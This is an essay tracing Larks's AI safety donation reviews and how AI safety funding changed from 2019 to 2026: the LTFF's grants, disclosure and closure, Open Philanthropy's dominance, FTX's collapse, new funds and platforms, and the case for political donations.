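By giving to the LTFF, however, Larks was paying other people to make such bets. In 2019 the fund's managers had resubmitted a grant that forum members had criticised harshly and, in Larks's view, accurately. Larks worried that some money might fund sinecures for members of the community. The grant was only 1.3% of the year's total, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then had to approve every grant, rejected it. By 2021 this approval was largely a formality, and Larks regretted losing the check. Larks also remained sceptical of the fund's regular grants for people to study and improve their skills.

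Larks preferred projects outside the San Francisco Bay Area because of a similar worry about social circles. They found the area expensive and dysfunctional and disliked having so much of the field in one place. One of the few LTFF grants they questioned in 2020 had helped a therapist move there.

A LessWrong commenter replied in 2021 that it would be better to compare results, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic with those of DeepMind in London, and added that the Bay Area had by far the best record in the world for producing technology companies. Larks doubted that so few organisations could settle the question, and said that location matters mainly when there is no better evidence and adds little once someone has read a group's papers. They thought, without having checked, that they had given more to Bay Area organisations than to others. This seems right, given their many years of donations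 to MIRI and later ones to CHAI, both in Berkeley. Their location preference probably matters most for new projects, which have no papers to read, and after 2019 Larks was leaving those to the LTFF.

### Who can evaluate the evaluators?

In 2021 Larks praised Open Philanthropy's staff as an extremely capable team that thought strategically, analysed grants well and gave useful feedback, though the team was arguably small for the amount of money it handled. Larks also repeated a point from Linch, a forum member, that Open Philanthropy's dominance of effective altruism funding had made it difficult to evaluate independently, because almost everyone able to judge its work had taken its money or might want to one day.

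The praise and the worry are compatible, but the worry makes the praise harder to interpret, since a field full of current and hopeful grantees would probably praise its main funder whether or not it deserved it. Larks did still criticise Open Philanthropy. They looked up the winners of its 2018 and 2019 fellowships for AI PhD students, and judged from the abstracts of their papers that over half had published nothing relevant to safety from 2019 to 2021. Only two had helped write a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told Larks that the fellowships were deliberately not limited to safety and were partly meant to build a community, but Larks found little sign that the winners worked together. Anyone could have done this check from public web pages, which suggests that a small donor with some spare time could still contribute scrutiny when their money was hardly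 needed.

Donors to the LTFF also gained little independence from Open Philanthropy. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Bergal worked for both at once. Larks had raised a similar worry about Nick Beckstead in 2017.

Larks was an evaluator too, and some readers deferred to them. In December 2019 Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, published *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* on Slate Star Codex. His laziest suggestion was to split a donation among the four EA Funds, including the LTFF. For AI safety he recommended Larks's review, and told readers who only wanted the answer to search for "conclusions" and decode the text, which Larks had put in cipher. For readers who didn't want to do that, he linked to the donation page of Larks's "top recommended charity". This defeated the purpose of the cipher, since readers could donate without opening the review. The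 link also presented one charity as Larks's top choice, although Larks had listed four planned gifts without ranking them.

Alexander did not defer to Larks on everything. He included MIRI in the same guide, and wrote that because it was so secretive, the decision to donate would probably depend on whether it had won the reader's "social trust", as it had won his.

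## 2022 to 2026: how the funding field changed after the reviews

Larks ended the series on 30 August 2022. In *Larks's Quick takes* (2022), they explained that they now had many conflicts of interest and that the reviews took a lot of time. Larks had written the reviews partly to stay involved in the community, and no longer needed them for that. They also thought a small donor could add much less than in 2016, because large funders now supported the field far better.

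Larks thought that if a small donor gave to a large organisation already supported by Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funging would cancel nearly all of the gift, because the big funder would give less. The donor could therefore pick any such organisation with much the same result. If the big funders have turned a large organisation down, a donor who supports it anyway is quite likely to be wrong. The remaining option is organisations too small for the big funders to have heard of, but Larks probably couldn't help donors find those.

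This view is more deferential than in 2017, when Larks worried about how much depended on one grantmaker's judgement. It also assumes that big funders reject organisations for lack of merit. A refusal for legal or political reasons is weak evidence about an organisation's quality.

Nuño Sempere, whose LTFF retrospective Larks had used, replied that the reviews could now do the most good by changing the big funders' minds. Gavin and colleagues later surveyed AI safety research and wrote that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations.

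*Public Fundraising has Positive Externalities* (Larks, December 2023) returned to the subject of small donors. It argued that an organisation which asks the public for money also spreads its ideas and hears criticism that one or two big funders would never send it. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that in his experience large donors were the ones willing to explain their doubts and listen to an answer. Larks answered that this could work badly when a funder has poor judgement, because an organisation may change its plans to please that funder. Small donors don't negotiate, so it is harder to work out what would please them. On this argument, a small donor's questions can be useful even when their money adds little. None of Larks's other forum posts up to January 2025 is about FTX, Open Philanthropy or the LTFF.

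### The collapse of FTX

In the 2021 review, Larks expected large and thoughtful grants from the FTX Foundation. In early 2022 the foundation launched its Future Fund, which planned to give $100m that year. *EA updates for April 2022* (2022) noted that this would put its giving at a similar level to Open Philanthropy's.

FTX collapsed about ten weeks after Larks ended the series, amid allegations that it had misused customers' money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 and warned that the fund might not be able to honour its grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX's 'Effective Altruism' Future Fund Team Resigns* (2022). The fund had committed about $160m by then. Nick Beckstead, the grantmaker Larks had worried about in 2017, co-signed *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022).

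The LTFF was already struggling to keep up with applications. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal reported that the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1m. The collapse brought in more applicants and made each decision matter more, because less money was available elsewhere. The median response time was 29 days, but some applicants waited much longer, which raised the mean to 54 days.

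By August 2023 the LTFF was short of money. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linch and calebp (2023) estimated that it could usefully grant $1m a month, but expected only about $700,000 from individuals over the next six months. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the projects he had looked at, far more than the fund could afford. Fundraisers have an interest in reporting a shortage, but the gap was large, and a donor who had concluded a year earlier that small gifts no longer mattered would have been wrong about the LTFF.

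Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022. In 2023 it replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5m. Bergal, who worked for both Open Philanthropy and the fund, stepped down as the fund's chair, partly to separate the two further. Within two weeks of the fund's appeal, other donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1m, or about $3.3m with the match.

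Linch and calebp acknowledged that under the old arrangement, an extra $1 from a donor could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less. If *v* is again the good a dollar does at the recipient and *w* is the good it does in Open Philanthropy's next-best use, a donation fully offset in this way was worth *w* per dollar. The match raised that to 3*v* − 2*w*, because each donated dollar brought the fund $2 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent on other projects. For a donor who thought the LTFF three times as good as those projects, this was a sevenfold increase. Larks had called matches tied to a single charity somewhat dishonest, but this one was meant to make the fund less dependent on one funder, a goal Larks would presumably have welcomed.

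### Coefficient Giving's share, and money from Anthropic

The shortage eased for the larger organisations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and was on track for over $1bn in 2026. It gave $160m to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, about as much as the FTX Future Fund had promised in total. Its three-year grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, was $68m, roughly what Larks thought Open Philanthropy spent on AI in 2021. Larks was probably right that a small gift adds almost nothing for groups like these.

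The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders and estimates what each gives. By its figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the group's total in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Both shares are rough because some money appears under two funders and many entries are guesses. The 2025 share may be too low, since a commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* thought Coefficient Giving's public database could be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

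In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, withdrew from a handful of smaller causes, as Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy explained in *An update from Good Ventures*. When a funder this large withdraws, it can leave gaps that no other funder is big enough to fill. Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager, argued that concern for Moskovitz's reputation increasingly limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. Open Philanthropy disputed his account, according to Longterm Wiki.

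The share falls in 2026 mostly because of two other funders. The bulletin forecasts $350m through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Money from Anthropic could matter more. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) mentions estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars could soon become available for philanthropy, largely from AI wealth. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, or when. According to the essay, Anthropic's employees would have to wait months after a stock market listing to sell their shares, so their money might come too late.

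The same essay predicted that many Anthropic employees would be too busy to choose grants and would leave the choice to advisers or pooled funds. If so, and if they all use the same advisers, the field will have many more donors without many more independent opinions. That would do little to address Larks's 2017 concern about judgement.

### The end of the LTFF

Larks gave through the LTFF in 2021 because it could reach small projects that Larks couldn't. The fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35m, but the bulletin puts its recent giving at about $3m a year, compared with $12m in 2022.

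Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave the reasons for the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). The managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants Parikh most wanted to make, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time Parikh began to avoid considering grants that the Centre would find difficult. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* had argued that many other funders were too worried about publicity to support controversial work. The LTFF was supposed to solve this problem but ended up with a milder form of it.

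Larks's 2021 complaint about disclosure also remained valid. Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed, and prioritized making more good grants over explaining them. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly. In 2026 the bulletin noted that the fund had not posted a payout report in a long time.

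Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, raised a more serious problem in reply to Bergal. The managers had so little time that they relied heavily on their own networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. They also relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of larger projects. This weakens the case for the LTFF as a way to reach strangers, and supports Larks's earlier fear that grantmakers over-fund their friends.

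About a quarter of the remaining $3.7m goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, promised a full-time team, grants typically below $150,000 and quarterly public reports, the first before the end of 2026. The fund will leave private grants out of its database but include them in its published totals, much as DevonFritz had proposed to the LTFF in 2021. The fund has no record yet, and Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so the new team should be judged on its own grants.

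Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, publishes everything, so donors can already inspect its record. It can pay within days, and some of its grants come from "regrantors", people who each decide alone how to spend a budget. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6m in total, an average of roughly $26,000. Manifund meets much of Larks's demand for openness, but donors still have to judge the projects or the people choosing them.

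Most of the LTFF's other remaining money goes through Habryka's new platform, *Lightcone Commons*, which was expected to distribute between $15m and $25m in its first round. As at SFF, funders read several evaluators' recommendations, decide how far to trust each evaluator, and split the cost of grants they agree on. This lets donors defer to someone other than the field's largest funder and read the recommendations behind each grant. But the platform excludes most of the people Larks wrote for, because Habryka wants funders who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, and suggests about ten hours of reading for those who don't already trust an evaluator.

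### Gifts that large funders cannot make

The clearest recent case for individual donors concerns election campaigns. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor who generally prefers to give through funds, explained in *Coming around to political donations* why he now plans to make political donations his main form of giving. Neither charities nor the donor-advised funds that hold much of the money Anthropic employees are likely to give can legally donate to candidates. US law also limits how much any one person, however rich, can give directly to a candidate. *We need unhobbled donors* puts the limit at $7,000. A large funder therefore can't fill a campaign's funding gap with one cheque, so individual donations rarely displace a large funder's money in the usual way.

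Kaufman first gave to Carrick Flynn, a candidate who worked on pandemic preparedness. Flynn was well funded but lost. In autumn 2025, Kaufman gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, after reading an analysis by Eric Neyman. Neyman called the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered, but warned in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* that political gifts are public and can affect a donor's career. Kaufman then gave to other candidates whom Neyman's group and others recommended. He was still partly deferring to others' judgment, but he could make gifts that foundations legally could not.

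Other donors are already using this route. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations worth more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026. That is enough to matter in a few races, but the contribution limits leave room for more people to give.

The case for funding lobbying groups is similar but a little weaker. In the US, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without the limits on ordinary charities, but its donors get no tax deduction. *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* reports that the AI industry spent over $100m on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest AI safety group of this type spent $310,000. A gift of $1,000 is noticeable next to that $310,000. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the largest funders will mostly avoid such groups. But Longview says it often makes or advises on grants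 to them, and Lightcone Commons accepts them, so a small donor's gift can still displace money from these funders.

All this weakens Larks's claim that a donor who backs what the big funders reject is probably wrong, because a foundation that doesn't fund a candidate may not have judged the candidate. But Larks's method would rarely have found these opportunities, because the reviews judged organisations mainly by their research and gave little weight to outreach.

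### The case for deferring

Longview Philanthropy (2025) made the fullest recent case for giving through funds. Professional grantmakers check references, know how much cash an organisation has and who else may fund it, and can make urgent grants within days. Few individuals who give once a year in their spare time can do this. Funds also help with what Longview calls the "waiting game", in which several donors want to support a group but each hopes another will pay, leaving the group unsure whether it can hire.

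Longview runs funds, so it benefits if donors accept this argument. But the argument mostly matches what Larks, who had nothing to gain from it, had concluded by 2022. It also answers Larks's concern about funging, at least for donors whose fund knows what the other funders plan to do.

Longview also listed exceptions, including political campaigns, donors with strong views that no fund shares, and donors who personally know someone able to test a promising idea for, say, $30,000. Larks had said they couldn't help donors find projects that the big funders had never heard of. That is true of a reviewer who works from published papers, but a donor may know the person who would run the project. Larks's 2017 rule that new projects should first raise money from people who know them well is consistent with that last exception.

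For everyone else, deferring became harder in 2026. Longview's fund for ordinary donors, which received $1.5m from 2,171 people in 2025 (about $690 each), is closing too. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can had relied on that fund and the LTFF for its recommendations on catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only one, a Longview fund for work on nuclear weapons, was ready to evaluate. They expect to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027.
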